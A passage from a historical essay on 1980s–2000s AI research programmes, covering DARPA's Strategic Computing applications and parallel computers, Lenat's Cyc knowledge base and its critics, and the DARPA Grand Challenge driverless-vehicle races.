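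Fuchi maintained at the closing conference that ICOT had achieved its real aim, a prototype parallel inference machine, and that outsiders had credited it with a much grander one. This is fair about the engineering, but MITI had encouraged the grander interpretation in 1981. Phillips reports that outside authors blamed excessive expectations, the difficulty of setting up a new kind of research centre in Japan, and researchers' lack of enthusiasm. Roland and Shiman were kinder, concluding that the project contributed substantially to Japan's computing infrastructure but did not put the country ahead of the United States. Gwern Branwen quotes the passage in *ARPA and SCI* (2018), an essay on their book.

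### Kahn's technology base and Cooper's applications

Most of what historians know about Strategic Computing comes from Roland and Shiman. DARPA commissioned their history, withdrew its support before they had finished, and never gave them complete access to its records. They describe a programme whose two founders disagreed about its purpose.

Kahn, who had helped design the internet's protocols, took over DARPA's Information Processing Techniques Office in 1979. In the mid-1970s George Heilmeier, then DARPA's director, had insisted on practical results and cut basic research in AI. Basic research fell from about 60 per cent of the office's budget at the start of the 1970s to 42 per cent by 1980. Kahn took the job on condition that the budget would grow. He believed that chips, parallel computers and AI were all about to advance rapidly, and that the United States would benefit if DARPA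 paid universities to work on them.

Japan's announcement came after Kahn had formed these views, and it gave him and Cooper a way to ask for new money. Both went to Japan and concluded that the Japanese were far behind and taking the wrong approach. Congress was more alarmed. When Cooper requested $50 million for the first year, a senior House Armed Services Committee staffer recommended that DARPA spend substantially more.

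In September 1982 Kahn proposed a six-year programme costing between $648 million and $730 million. Almost all of it was general research, and he expected only one or two military applications to get under way in that time. Cooper, who had run a NASA space-flight centre and wanted more of DARPA's money to reach industry, thought he could not sell this plan. Members of Congress had told him privately that they would need a clear, hard-hitting proposal. He wanted to know what the programme would give a commander in the field, when it would do so, and why it should cost $700 million rather than $600 million. In terms of the investment condition, Kahn was arguing that p had risen, while Congress wanted to know V.

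Kahn compared Cooper's demand to asking the explorers Lewis and Clark to describe in advance what they would find. He thought DARPA should build what he called a technology base, a general stock of chips, machines and software, and let uses emerge from it. Cooper thought a few ambitious applications, with deadlines, would show researchers what to build. Kahn's view was technology-push, while Cooper's resembled demand-pull, except that DARPA was choosing the applications itself and hoping the armed services would want them.

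In September 1983, while Kahn was in hospital for an operation, Cooper had Lynn Conway rewrite the plan with a small team. Conway was an expert on chip design who had just joined DARPA from Xerox. Kahn's drafts had worked upwards from better chips to better computers, then to AI and its uses, whereas Conway's version started with applications and worked down to chips. Kahn found her version inflammatory. He agreed to add the timetables Cooper wanted, provided that nobody's name appeared on the document.

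### What the applications were supposed to pull

The result was DARPA's *Strategic Computing*, published in October 1983. It chose three applications, one for each armed service. One criterion was that the "application must provide an effective 'pull' on the new generation technology," so each was supposed to need technology that did not yet exist.

All three depended on expert systems, programs that apply rules written down from human specialists to a narrow field. A rule might say that if fuel pressure is falling while the pump is running, the pilot should suspect a stuck valve. Expert systems in 1983 had about 2,000 rules and could apply 50 to 100 of them a second. The most powerful conventional computers ran 30 to 40 million instructions a second. DARPA estimated that it would need much more:

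| Application | Intended user | Estimated requirement |
|---|---|---|
| Autonomous Land Vehicle | Army | 6,500 rules, applied at 7,000 a second; 10–100 billion instructions a second for vision |
| Pilot's Associate | Air Force | Several thousand rules just to monitor an aircraft's basic systems, at perhaps 100 times existing speeds |
| Battle management | Navy | 20,000 rules; 10 billion instructions a second |

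The vehicle's vision system alone needed a computer that was at least 250 times as fast as the best conventional machine, took up no more than 15 cubic feet and used less than a kilowatt of power.

DARPA did have an example of a simpler method failing. In a recent conflict, one side had relied on a computerised radar to track aircraft automatically. The other side, which owned the same radar, sent in aircraft in groups of four that split up in four directions as they came over the horizon. The radar followed the middle of the group until it had lost all four. The fix was logically simple, but nobody in the field could change the program, so engineers at home took several days to write new software and fly it out. This was a good argument for computers that soldiers could correct themselves, but a weaker one for the machines in the table, since an easily reprogrammed radar would have been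 enough.

DARPA expected to spend about $600 million in the first five years. It allotted the applications $48 million of the $295 million planned for the first three years, or 16 per cent. Even after Conway's rewriting, most of the money went to Kahn's technology base. Roland and Shiman put the programme's cost over the decade at about $1 billion on top of DARPA's existing computer research.

The plan also had a timing problem. Congress was paying for applications, so work on them had to begin at about the same time as the research they depended on. As Roland and Shiman point out, engineers could not design a system around components that nobody had invented. If they used components already on the market, the applications would create little demand for new research.

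### The Pilot's Associate

The Pilot's Associate was to be an electronic crew member that monitored the aircraft's systems, revised the mission plan and suggested tactics. The Good Science Project, a research-policy group, published a history of all three applications that draws heavily on Roland and Shiman. According to this history, DARPA gave McDonnell Aircraft $8.8 million in 1986 for a version that would help attack ground targets, and gave Lockheed $13.2 million for one that would help in air combat. Each company was willing to pay half the development cost because it hoped for an advantage in bidding to build the Air Force's next fighter. The Air Force's own laboratory did most of the planning. This application had a buyer in the Air Force, although the companies mainly wanted to sell it an aircraft.

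The engineers divided the work among five expert systems. One monitored the aircraft, another assessed the situation outside, two handled mission planning and tactics, and the fifth communicated with the pilot. In March 1988 Lockheed tested its version in a simulated cockpit. The system dealt with a stuck fuel valve, made a new plan when circumstances changed, advised the pilot on evasive action and released flares. But the computing for 30 minutes of flight took 180 minutes.

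The system was six times too slow, but if computers doubled in speed every two years, they would close the gap in a little over five, and DARPA expected its parallel machines to close it sooner. After a second demonstration in November 1989, the Air Force began preparing a version to fly.

More serious problems appeared when the engineers tried to make the system cope with realistic combat. Each expert system pursued its own objective, so they sometimes gave the pilot contradictory advice. Lockheed's team found a way to infer what the pilot was trying to do, which made the advice more consistent. But the system could not recognise some enemy manoeuvres or accurately predict where the two aircraft would end up after them, and a faster computer would not have fixed this. By about 1991 it was clear that the system would not enter service. Sheila Banks and Carl Lizza, who worked on the project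 for the Air Force, wrote in 1991 that it "often needed nonexistent technology to implement the design." They saw exposing those gaps as part of its purpose.

### The Autonomous Land Vehicle

The Army had not asked for a robotic vehicle and declined to help pay for one. DARPA wanted it because it would force progress in computer vision. Clinton Kelly, who helped define the applications, asked experienced vision researchers what they could achieve and by when. He thought their answers were too cautious and added about 20 per cent. The researchers objected, and the two sides compromised. Ronald Ohlander, who managed DARPA's vision research, still considered the project "a real stretch."

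The plan was for a vehicle that could travel 50 km across country, at up to 60 km/h, on a reconnaissance mission. Martin Marietta, an aerospace company, won a 42-month contract worth $10.6 million, and the University of Maryland supplied the first vision software. A camera on the roof filmed the road ahead. The software looked for sharp changes in the picture that might be the edges of the road, calculated a centre line between them, and plotted a path for the vehicle. If the software could not make sense of a picture, it used a path consistent with the previous pictures.

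Martin Marietta passed its early tests:

| Demonstration | Result or requirement |
|---|---|
| May 1985 | About 1 km of road in about 1,000 seconds, or 3.6 km/h |
| November 1985 | 10 km/h on straight road and 3 km/h on a sharp bend, with a turn at a junction |
| 1986 | 20 km/h on a 10 km track with junctions and some obstacles |

In the first test, the vision software steered for only about 85 per cent of the distance. For the rest, the vehicle had moved faster than the software could process images and was following the fallback path. For the second test, the engineers added a laser scanner and gave the vehicle a digital map of the track.

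These results were less general than they looked, because not every edge in an image is the edge of a road. Roland and Shiman, quoted by Branwen, describe how tree shadows and asphalt patches could confuse a vehicle's software. It could tell the road from the dirt beside it until other vehicles tracked dirt onto the road. In autumn it faltered again when the lower sun glittered on polished pebbles in the road surface. An obstacle-avoidance program worked on roads but not in a car park.

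DARPA's timetable made matters worse. The agency brought the first demonstration forward by six months, invited journalists and kept adding events, and Martin Marietta sometimes began preparing for one demonstration soon after finishing the last. In one two-month period its staff ran 400 tests. They chose conservative equipment and wrote software for the next test track. DARPA had meant the application to draw new techniques out of the laboratories, but the company had too little time to try them.

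Ohlander reacted by paying Carnegie Mellon University to build a rival, the NavLab, at $1.2 million for the first two vehicles. It could carry the computers and the students who programmed them, so the students could correct mistakes on the spot. It was often very slow, but the researchers had no speed targets and could concentrate on making it accurate. From 1986 they also passed software to Martin Marietta. In the summer of 1987 the company's vehicle drove across open country for the first time on a route it had chosen itself, steering around gullies, bushes and rocks.

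That November, DARPA asked a panel of officials and researchers to review the project. Takeo Kanade of Carnegie Mellon praised the company's efforts but called the programme "too much demo-driven." DARPA dropped the remaining milestones and kept the vehicle as a test bed for other researchers, few of whom wanted to use it. The test bed alone would have cost $3 million to $4 million a year, on top of the more than $13 million already spent, and the Army still had no requirement for it. One officer complained that the vehicle was slow, huge and painted white. DARPA cancelled the programme in April 1988, days after Kelly left the agency. Driverless cars became practical only with another generation of vehicles and very different software.

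### Battle management

Battle management began with more modest work than the other two and had a more committed customer. Carnegie Mellon had been developing a system for ships since the 1970s, and DARPA already had a joint project with the Navy on the aircraft carrier *Carl Vinson* when it wrote its plan. Strategic Computing expanded this work and added a system for the Pacific Fleet's headquarters at Pearl Harbor. The Navy helped fund both.

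At Pearl Harbor, DARPA and the Navy set up a test room close to the operations centre. It received the same data as the centre but could not affect real operations. Experienced officers tried the software on the day's actual information and told the developers what was wrong with it. The equipment arrived in 1985. The first of five expert systems, for planning which forces a task required, followed in June 1986. Users could question it in English, using a vocabulary of almost 5,000 words, including naval terms.

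The system helped staff keep track of ships in the Pacific. By 1987, according to the Good Science Project, it could do some tasks in as little as 90 minutes that had previously taken 15 hours. The system for individual ships was also useful in exercises from 1986, though it could not yet keep up with events in real time.

This was much less than the system DARPA had described in 1983, which would guess the enemy's intentions, simulate the result of each possible response and revise its own rules after the battle. The part that worked helped with planning and bookkeeping, where people had already put most of the information into words and numbers. Many of Carnegie Mellon's researchers had no security clearance, so they had to develop their software with invented data and hand it over to the Navy twice a year. It still worked well enough on the real data.

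Of the three applications, only the one with the keenest buyer entered service. That fits demand-pull, but with only three cases it is hard to separate the buyer's effect from the problem's difficulty. The Air Force was keen on the Pilot's Associate, which failed. An enthusiastic Army might have given the land vehicle more realistic tests, but telling shadows from roads would have been just as hard.

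### Why software became the reverse salient

Kahn and his colleagues believed that computing power was the component holding AI back, so DARPA made faster machines a large part of the programme. The machines arrived, but expert systems did not improve enough to take advantage of them.

One reason was that people had to write the rules. The 475 rules in MYCIN, a medical expert system of the 1970s, took its developers 20 person-years. At that rate, the 20,000 rules for battle management would have taken more than 800 person-years. Better tools had made the work quicker by the 1980s, but people still had to interview specialists and resolve contradictions between rules. Faster processors did not speed up those tasks. Each added rule could also interfere with existing ones.

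DARPA hoped to save labour with a generic expert system, a standard program that specialists could fill with knowledge about aircraft, ships or roads. It gave IntelliCorp and Teknowledge contracts for a program that could handle 30,000 rules and apply 12,000 a second. Jack Schwartz, who took over the computing office in late 1987, decided to end both contracts. Application developers then relied on software written separately for each job. Saul Amarel, Schwartz's predecessor, later said that there was no universal mechanism for solving problems and that the right method depended on what was known about the problem. Expert systems also tended to fail abruptly on cases just outside those their authors had foreseen.

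Parallel computers were also badly matched to this kind of software. Kahn had explained the difficulty in a draft of May 1983. To forecast the weather, a programmer can divide the map into squares in advance and give each processor one square. In a program that reasons with symbols, the next step often depends on the result of the last, so it is hard to know beforehand how to share out the work. The effect on speed can be severe. If a fraction s of the work has to happen in sequence and n processors share the rest equally, the program runs faster by a factor of

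1 / (s + (1 − s)/n)

If one-tenth of the work must be done in sequence, 1,000 processors give a speedup of 1/(0.1 + 0.0009), or about 9.9. Almost all of the extra processors are wasted, and buying 1,000 more would raise the speedup only to about 9.95.

Hardware was sometimes at fault. The land vehicle's first demonstration showed that its computers were too slow, and Branwen argues that AI in the 1980s lacked both the necessary computing power and methods that could have used it. As with IBM's early speech program, though, slowness was the easier problem to fix. Vision researchers did not know which program would recognise a road in all weathers, even with unlimited running time.

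### The parallel computers that outlived the programme

Strategic Computing did better in computer design. Steven Squires, who managed this part of the programme, funded several competing types of parallel computer. One was the Connection Machine, built by a new company called Thinking Machines. Its first version could have up to 65,536 very simple processors. Other projects linked fewer, more powerful processors.

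Many of the designers used MOSIS, a service that DARPA had started in 1979 to make chips for researchers. University groups sent in their designs electronically, and MOSIS combined designs from several groups on one wafer, the silicon disc that manufacturers cut into chips, so that the groups shared the cost. According to Branwen, finished chips came back within two months for a few hundred dollars, and the service handled 1,880 projects in 1989, its busiest year. Its users worked on early graphics chips and on simplified processor designs that later became common.

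Thinking Machines sold about 90 per cent of its computers to federal agencies or defence contractors, according to *Computer technology*, John Alic's 2003 review of Roland and Shiman's book in Issues in Science and Technology. The company went bankrupt in 1994. Modern computers do not copy its dense grid of tiny processors, but they do divide work among many processors. Branwen credits DARPA with helping to show that people could build, program and sell such machines.

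From about 1990, DARPA folded Strategic Computing into a larger government programme for high-performance computing. Its managers stopped describing machine intelligence as the goal and spoke instead of "grand challenges", large scientific calculations that suited parallel computers. This was technology-push, because DARPA had built the machines for AI and found other customers for them when they could not be used for AI.

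### The savings claimed for DART

The American armed forces used DART (Dynamic Analysis and Replanning Tool), a program for planning military transport, in the Gulf War of 1990–91. Supporters of Strategic Computing often cite it as proof that the programme paid for itself. Moving an army overseas means matching thousands of loads to ships and aircraft with limited space, then revising the schedule whenever something is late. A program that quickly shows which loads will miss their dates can be useful for this.

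According to Branwen, Roland and Shiman write that DART saved the Defense Department more than Strategic Computing had cost, which would mean more than $1 billion. The source they cite, a 2002 article by Hedberg, attributes to Victor Reis the bolder claim that within a few months DART had repaid everything DARPA had invested in AI over 30 years.

Neither version comes with a calculation. Working out the saving would require knowing how much shipping the planners would have wasted with their old methods. Reis had been DARPA's director during the war and had a reason to think well of the agency's work. The saving is possible, since the war cost around $60 billion and $1 billion would have been less than 2 per cent of that. But a saving of that size in transport alone needs better evidence than a director's recollection. DART is good evidence that AI planning software was useful in a war, but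 it does not establish that Strategic Computing made a profit.

DARPA can fairly claim to have anticipated this use. In 1983 it wrote that its battle-management technology might also help with logistics, and in 1984 an advisory panel recommended logistics as an application.

### Failure, by-products or bad timing

Roland and Shiman state that the programme never achieved the machine intelligence it had promised. This is correct by the standard of DARPA's own plan, since the pilot's assistant and the robotic vehicle never entered service and the naval system did only part of its intended job. Alic thinks calling the programme a failure is misleading, because it mixed research with development, its goals changed repeatedly, and military equipment can take 15 or 20 years to reach the field. His objection is reasonable for the research on chips and computers, but less convincing for the applications,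 because DARPA had published numerical targets for them to get funding.

The programme's by-products included DART, the parallel computers and better speech recognition. By 1987 a system at Carnegie Mellon could recognise 1,000 words in real time with an accuracy of over 90 per cent. But some of this progress might have happened without Strategic Computing, since DARPA was already supporting computer science and companies were spending heavily on chips.

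Branwen argues that the time was not ripe, and that an agency as small as DARPA can speed up a technology that is nearly ready but cannot force one whose other ingredients are missing. Autonomous vehicles needed computers thousands of times faster and software that learned from examples, and no manager could have obtained either in 1985. Branwen thinks this matters more than the quarrels between officials that fill much of Roland and Shiman's book. Roland and Shiman partly agree, concluding that the programme went where the technology allowed. Although Kahn had been as sure as anyone that AI was ripe, they judge his reluctance to promise applications more realistic in hindsight than Cooper's confidence.

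Explaining a failure by calling the technology unripe is circular if the failure is the only evidence. In this case, some people gave the warning beforehand. The vision researchers told Kelly that his timetable was too short. In 1984, the Defense Science Board's advisory panel supported the programme, but two of its members, Frederick Brooks and Robert Everett, dissented. Brooks had led the software development for IBM's most important computer of the 1960s, and Everett had worked on the country's first computerised air-defence system. They doubted that AI was as advanced as DARPA claimed. Everett thought that the armed forces needed a better understanding of their problems more than they needed faster computers. Brooks feared that a generation of talented young scientists would waste its time on problems nobody could yet solve.

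Brooks recommended that DARPA concentrate instead on powerful microcomputers, which ordinary buyers were already encouraging manufacturers to improve. Roland and Shiman find it remarkable that Kahn gave so little attention to the personal computer, which had been on sale since 1977. Companies competing for those buyers eventually spent far more on research than DARPA's $1 billion.

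## Cyc and the attempt to encode common sense

In 1984, while DARPA was paying for faster computers to run expert systems, the American computer scientist Douglas Lenat began a project to fix what he considered the real weakness of these systems, their lack of knowledge about the world. A program for diagnosing infections, for example, contained no information about what a person was. Lenat's project, Cyc (from "encyclopedia"), was an attempt to write down the everyday knowledge that people never bother to state, in a form that a program could reason with. Its first funder was the Microelectronics and Computer Technology Corporation (MCC), a research consortium that American computer and chip companies had formed largely in response to Japan's Fifth Generation project. Lenat worked on Cyc until he died in 2023.

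### How a sensible rule goes wrong

An expert system works by chaining its rules together. A medical system might contain one rule that a patient with a fever and a stiff neck may have meningitis, and another that a patient who may have meningitis needs a spinal tap. Given the fever and the stiff neck, the program applies the first rule, adds the conclusion to its list of facts, and then applies the second rule.

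*CYC* (Lenat, Prakash and Shepherd, 1985) describes a rule that a specialist might add to such a system: if the doctor asks the patient "Do you have x?" and the patient answers yes, then the patient has x. The rule looks harmless and may work in many cases, but it fails if a patient thinks hypertension means feeling tense and says yes when asked about it. The program then records high blood pressure and reasons from it.

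The specialist can add an exception for words that patients misunderstand, and another for subjects they might lie about. Each exception needs a list that somebody has to update as medical vocabulary and what people find embarrassing change. The program cannot help, because it treats "patient" and "ask" only as labels. Lenat and colleagues showed how little the rule contains by rewriting it as "if the result of F083(A,B,C) was D, conclude F002(B,C)". The original seems sensible only to a reader who already knows about doctors, patients and interviews.

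John McCarthy, one of the founders of AI, complained in 1983 that expert systems were "brittle", meaning that they were hard to extend beyond the cases their designers had in mind and usually failed to detect when they had reached their limits.

### Lenat's cure and his estimate of the work

Lenat thought people cope with surprises by falling back on more general knowledge or by drawing an analogy to a distant subject. A doctor who has run out of standard treatments, for example, might think of an infection as an invading army and try to contain it. A program could do the same only if it held an immense amount of knowledge about everything.

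A large store of knowledge would also make new knowledge easier to add. To describe Britannia metal, someone could copy the entry for pewter and change whatever was different. Lenat believed machine learning had disappointed people because learning happens at the edge of what one already knows, so a program that knows almost nothing can learn very little. People would therefore have to enter the first part of the store by hand.

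The 1985 plan was to take about 400 articles of different types from a one-volume encyclopedia and encode both what they said and what their writers assumed the reader knew. A larger staff of 10 to 50 would then encode the remaining 30,000 or so by copying and editing existing entries. Most articles were one paragraph long, and Lenat and colleagues allowed one paragraph per person per day, which came to about 150 person-years. An average article in 1985 required dozens of new common-sense entries, but they guessed that after a few thousand articles they would need only about one new entry for every ten articles. If all went well, the program might read some of the last articles itself.

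Lenat (1995), in *CYC*, dated the start of this change to the mid-1990s and had very high hopes for the following ten years. He recalled that in 1984 he and Mary Shepherd thought they had little chance of success but saw no alternative. In terms of the investment condition, they believed that B, the yield of the simpler methods, was close to zero on this problem, so even a small p could justify the attempt.

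### A forecast made during the boom

In the early 1980s most people in the field were enthusiastic, and expert-system companies were attracting investors. Lenat's pessimism was therefore a presumptive anomaly, in Constant's sense, and McCarthy had written down much of the diagnosis the year before Cyc began. Lenat had also seen methods stop making progress in his own research. His program AM, finished in 1976, rediscovered mathematical ideas such as prime numbers and then ran out of interesting things to try. Its successor, Eurisko, could create new rules for its own use but eventually ran out as well.

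Cyc fits the demand-pull account of how large systems begin better than the Fifth Generation project does, because it was designed to fix a specific failure. But a researcher identified that failure and designed the project, and MCC was paying for technology that its members might use later. It is less clear that customers wanted the failure fixed.

The market for expert systems shrank at the end of the 1980s. Several of the industry's pioneers met in 2018 to discuss why, and the Computer History Museum's *AI* (2018) records their disagreement. Brad Allen of Inference, an expert-system company, blamed federal money for giving the companies a false idea of their market. A month after Inference first shipped its product, it was taking in $1 million a month, but the buyers were early adopters who then decided the software was too expensive or that they could do the work themselves. Paul Harmon,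 who had written a newsletter about the industry, thought few companies had ever needed a large expert system and that a simpler program was enough for many jobs. Lenat disagreed and said the tools were too complicated. Customers typically began by switching off the advanced features.

Edward Feigenbaum, who had helped found two of the companies, repeated what the president of Fujitsu Laboratories had told him in 1987: "it's too hard to get the knowledge." Of these explanations, only Feigenbaum's describes a problem that Cyc was meant to solve. The speakers were recalling events from 30 years earlier, and the founders among them had reasons to prefer some explanations to others. But if Harmon was right, fixing brittleness would not have saved the industry.

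### How Cyc draws a conclusion

Cyc's basic unit is the assertion, a single statement in a formal language. At first Lenat's team described each thing by filling in slots, such as the colour or hardness of coke. This was awkward for statements like "Austin is between Dallas and San Antonio" or "Israel believes the US wanted something", so the team moved to an extended version of predicate calculus, the standard notation of mathematical logic.

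Consider two sentences that McCarthy had suggested to the team: "Napoleon died on St. Helena. Wellington was saddened." A reader knows at once that Wellington outlived Napoleon, although neither sentence mentions it. In simplified form, a program can reach the same conclusion like this:

1. Wellington reacted to Napoleon's death.
2. Anyone who reacts to an event is aware of it.
3. Anyone who becomes aware of an event is alive at the time.
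4. Nobody can become aware of an event before it happens.
5. So Wellington was alive after Napoleon died.

Only the first line comes from the text. The next three are general assertions that the program can reuse for any person and any event.

Cyc was supposed to repair the doctor's rule with the same kind of reasoning. It would have assertions that asking is a kind of communicating, and that communicating works only if the listener understands and the speaker wants to tell the truth. Answering also depends on memory. By negating each of these conditions, the program could produce the missing exceptions: the patient misunderstood the question, did not want to answer truthfully, or remembered wrongly. The specialist would not have to think of them. Lenat and colleagues offered this as an illustration of what Cyc could do for expert systems, so it is evidence that the design was coherent, but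 not that it worked.

Everyday knowledge also contradicts itself. You can usually see people's noses but not their hearts, but in total darkness you can see neither, and during heart surgery you can see the heart. Lenat's team dealt with this by placing every assertion in one or more contexts, each with its own assumptions, and allowing contexts to contradict each other. If Cyc takes the assertion about noses into the context of a dark room, it must also bring the assumption that there is enough light, which removes the contradiction.

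Within a context, most of Cyc's assertions are true only by default. The team first gave each one a numerical certainty, but dozens of people were making up numbers for hundreds of thousands of rules, and the scheme became unmanageable. Cyc instead collects arguments for and against a conclusion and compares them. To keep this reasonably fast, the designers accepted that Cyc would sometimes miss a conclusion that followed from its own assertions.

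### Size, money and customers

By 1995 Cyc had taken a person-century of work and contained about a million assertions entered by hand. Lenat had once thought roughly that many would be enough, but by 1994 he had raised his target from 1 million rules to 2 million and then to 4 million. In *CYC-O*, a 1994 WIRED interview, he explained the increases: "We drastically underestimated how ambiguous humans are." He added that another 20 to 40 million things would have to be entered over the next decade.

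Afflictor's *Unfortunately, Not All Facts Are So Clear-Cut* quotes the writer David Auerbach, who reports that Lenat later estimated 100 million, when Cyc had 5 million. Auerbach blames exceptions. "Cats have four legs" is false of some injured cats, and each added exception may need its own exceptions.

Lenat pointed out that the number of assertions is a poor measure of knowledge. Cyc had about 1,000 occupations, and the team could have written a rule for each of the 499,500 pairs, such as "doctors are rarely plumbers". Instead, it wrote one rule that two occupations rarely overlap unless one is a special case of the other. Published totals may also count different things. WIRED's *One Genius' Lonely Crusade to Teach a Computer Common Sense* (2016) gives a total of 15 million rules.

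The best available figures come from an essay by Yuxi Liu, based on archival research and quoted in *Obituary for Cyc* (mjtsai, 2025). Liu estimates that Cyc took about 2,000 person-years and $200 million to produce about 30 million assertions, or roughly $7 an assertion. The 1985 estimate of 150 person-years is not directly comparable because it covered only one encyclopedia, but Lenat had expected that much work to bring Cyc close to the point where it could learn from text.

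In the mid-1990s Lenat moved the project into a company, Cycorp. Military and intelligence agencies probably supplied about half of its funding until 2010, and commercial customers were supplying all of it by 2016. According to WIRED, Goldman Sachs used Cyc to monitor its computer systems, and a document leaked by Edward Snowden indicates that the National Security Agency used it to look for terrorist threats in international communications.

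The Cleveland Clinic used Cyc to find patients for medical studies. MIT Technology Review's *An AI with 30 Years Worth of Knowledge Finally Goes to Work* (2016) explains that a doctor could type "Find patients with bacteria after a pericardial window" (a heart operation), and the system was meant to return suitable patients with its reasons for choosing each. To do this, the developers had to add new medical knowledge to Cyc, much as they would have for an ordinary expert system.

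### Pratt's questions and a chemistry exam

Vaughan Pratt, a computer scientist at Stanford University, was one of the few outsiders who had a chance to test Cyc, in a short session in 1994. He told Stanford Magazine that both its knowledge and its reasoning fell short of what had been claimed. The mailing-list post *Re: IP: Birth of a Thinking Machine* gives a secondhand example from the visit. Cyc had an assertion that bread is food but could not conclude that bread is not a drink, because nobody had entered the fact that food and drink are normally different things.

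Without one assertion of this kind, a program cannot answer the same question about any food it has on record. Gaps were to be expected after only ten years, and a single session is a small sample. But Cyc was supposed to fail less abruptly than an expert system, and here it failed on a question that a child could answer. According to the post, Cyc did much better when its staff had entered material on a subject before questioning it on that subject.

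Project Halo was a more careful test of that second ability. Vulcan, owned by Microsoft co-founder Paul Allen, wanted a "Digital Aristotle" that could answer questions about all of science. In October 2002 it began a pilot with teams from Cycorp and the German company Ontoprise, and a third led by the research institute SRI International. According to UT Austin's *Intelligent, Knowledgeable Systems*, each team had four months to build a system that could do well on an Advanced Placement chemistry exam, which American school pupils take for university credit. The teams encoded 70 pages of a textbook and received 50 sample questions. The exam used new questions, and graders marked both the answers and the explanations.

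All three systems performed about as well as the median human candidate, which was better than the teams had expected. Cyc scored lower on its explanations. They were almost always correct, but they included every step of the arithmetic, which obscured the chemistry. Encoding cost about $10,000 a page, according to Semantic MediaWiki's *Project Halo*, so a 1,000-page textbook would cost $10 million.

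Vulcan chose chemistry partly because it did not require a program to interpret diagrams or handle uncertainty, so the exam provides little evidence about common sense. It does bear on Lenat's claim that a large store of knowledge makes new knowledge easier to add. Cycorp brought 14,000 existing concepts to the project and Ontoprise started from nothing, yet Cyc did not clearly perform better.

### Lenat's critics and his defence

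Liu concludes that Cyc failed, because the breakthrough in learning that Lenat repeatedly predicted never came. Liu also found that Cyc's known commercial uses relied on standard methods that companies such as Oracle and IBM offered too, and saw no sign that its common sense gave it an advantage. Cycorp kept much of its work private, so Liu may have missed some successes, though a company with good results would normally have wanted to publish some of them. Cyc did better by the narrower standard of whether buyers got what they paid for, since it supported a small company for decades, which is unusual.

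Lenat's defenders can separate his diagnosis from his method. In *Remembering Doug Lenat (1950–2023) and His Quest to Capture the World*, Wolfram (2023) agrees wholeheartedly that AI needs a lot of knowledge about the world, but treats the best way to encode it as a separate question. Cycorp also defends the method in *Cyc is a revolutionary AI platform* (2021), arguing that machine learning finds correlations rather than causes, needs a lot of data and cannot explain its results. These criticisms are reasonable, but they do not show that Cyc solved the problems it was built for.

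Lenat himself had been more open-minded in 1995. He asked how far people would get with something simpler that lacked everyday knowledge, and answered that nobody knew and that they would find out from experience.

### Common sense from ordinary text

In 1995 Lenat gave the example "The police arrested the demonstrators because they feared violence." "They" means the police, but if "feared" becomes "advocated", it means the demonstrators. Lenat wrote that statistics about words could not resolve such cases. In 2011 the computer scientist Hector Levesque proposed a test of similar pairs, the Winograd Schema Challenge. By 2019 language models, which learn by predicting missing or next words in huge collections of text, got about 90 per cent of them right. Some pairs were easier than Levesque intended because one answer was more closely associated with the surrounding words.

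Lenat's other example was translation. Japanese has different words for hot and cold water, so a translator has to work out whether the water in a kettle has been heated. Language models could hardly have overtaken specialised translation systems if they often failed on sentences that require this kind of inference.

They acquired this ability without a team writing down what everyone knows. Hardly anyone writes that you have to be awake to eat, but in many stories people wake up and then have breakfast, and a program that reflects this order will predict the next word more accurately. Lenat was right that encyclopedias leave common sense out, but he underestimated how much of it a program could recover from enough ordinary writing. In 1984 there was far too little digital text and computing power to test this.

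Language models have therefore answered much of the first half of McCarthy's complaint, since they can handle subjects that nobody prepared them for. The second half still applies, because they can give a wrong answer as fluently as a right one, whereas Cyc's conclusions come with a chain of assertions that a person can check. According to Digital Watch's *Limits of Rule-Based AI*, Lenat came to favour a hybrid of Cyc and language models. *A Community-driven vision for a new Knowledge Resource for AI* (Chaudhri, Baru and colleagues, 2025) reports that the goal of a comprehensive store of knowledge like Cyc persists in the field. The 32 people who wrote it include veterans of both the Cycorp and the SRI teams in Project Halo.

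## Driverless vehicles from a military mandate to robotaxis

In October 2000, the US Congress passed a defence authorisation act for the 2001 fiscal year that set the armed forces a goal that "by 2015, one-third of the operational ground combat vehicles are unmanned" (quoted in DARPA, 2006). The Army had never asked for the Autonomous Land Vehicle that DARPA built in the 1980s, but now the demand came from Congress, which approves the military budget.

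This was still not demand in the strict sense, because Congress set a goal without ordering any vehicles. It also asked only for "unmanned remotely controlled technology", which could include a truck that a soldier steers by radio. DARPA took on the harder problem of a vehicle that drives itself.

### Why DARPA offered a prize

According to DARPA's *Grand Challenge 2004 Final Report* (2004), only a few research groups were working on self-driving ground vehicles. Their programs needed so much computing that the prototypes moved very slowly, and the researchers were counting on faster chips to speed them up. The armed forces needed an average speed of at least 15 to 20 mph. Congress had recently given DARPA the power to award prizes, and with 2015 approaching, the agency decided that a prize would be the quickest and cheapest way to bring in new people.

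With a prize, anyone eligible can enter and DARPA pays only for a result, whereas under a contract it chooses a team and pays for its work even if the vehicle fails. DARPA barred the teams from spending federal money on their entries, so universities, companies and hobbyists had to find their own funding. DARPA's Colonel Negron told AFCEA, an association for military communications and electronics, that the agency would repeat the race until somebody won or its authority to award prizes expired in 2007.

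### The three races

| | March 2004 | October 2005 | November 2007 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Course | 142 miles of desert | 132 miles of desert | About 60 miles of streets, with traffic |
| Applicants | 106 | 195 | 89 |
| Vehicles in the final | 15, of which 2 withdrew | 23 | 11 |
| Finishers | None | 5, of which 4 took under 10 hours | 6 |
| Winner or best entry | Sandstorm, 7.4 miles | Stanley, 6 hours 53 minutes | Boss, just over 4 hours |
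| Prize money | $1 million, unclaimed | $2 million | $2 million, $1 million and $500,000 |

In 2004 Carnegie Mellon University's Sandstorm went the furthest, but it left the road on a mountain bend and got stuck on a bank of earth. A rock the size of a football stopped another vehicle. One flipped over on its first right-angled turn, and four never left the starting area. DARPA called the event a success anyway, citing 450 television news items and more than 200 emails from people interested in the next race. Those figures are evidence of publicity but little help in judging whether the technology had advanced.

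Nineteen months later, Stanford University's Stanley averaged 19.1 mph and beat Sandstorm by about 11 minutes. All but one of the 23 vehicles went farther than the best vehicle of 2004. The fifth finisher, a large truck called TerraMax, had to stop overnight for the safety of the crew following it and exceeded the ten-hour limit.

The 2007 race, the Urban Challenge, took place on the streets of a disused air force base in California. DARPA put 30 cars with professional drivers on the course, and the robots had to merge, park and take their turn at junctions. Teams received a map two days before the race but got their routes only five minutes before starting. Two of the robots collided at low speed. Stanford's Junior crossed the line first, but the judges also considered how well each vehicle had driven (MIT Technology Review, *champion robot car declared*, 2007) and gave first prize to Carnegie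 Mellon's Boss. The course had no pedestrians, cyclists or traffic lights, so even the winner was far from ready to work as a taxi.

### How Stanley found the road

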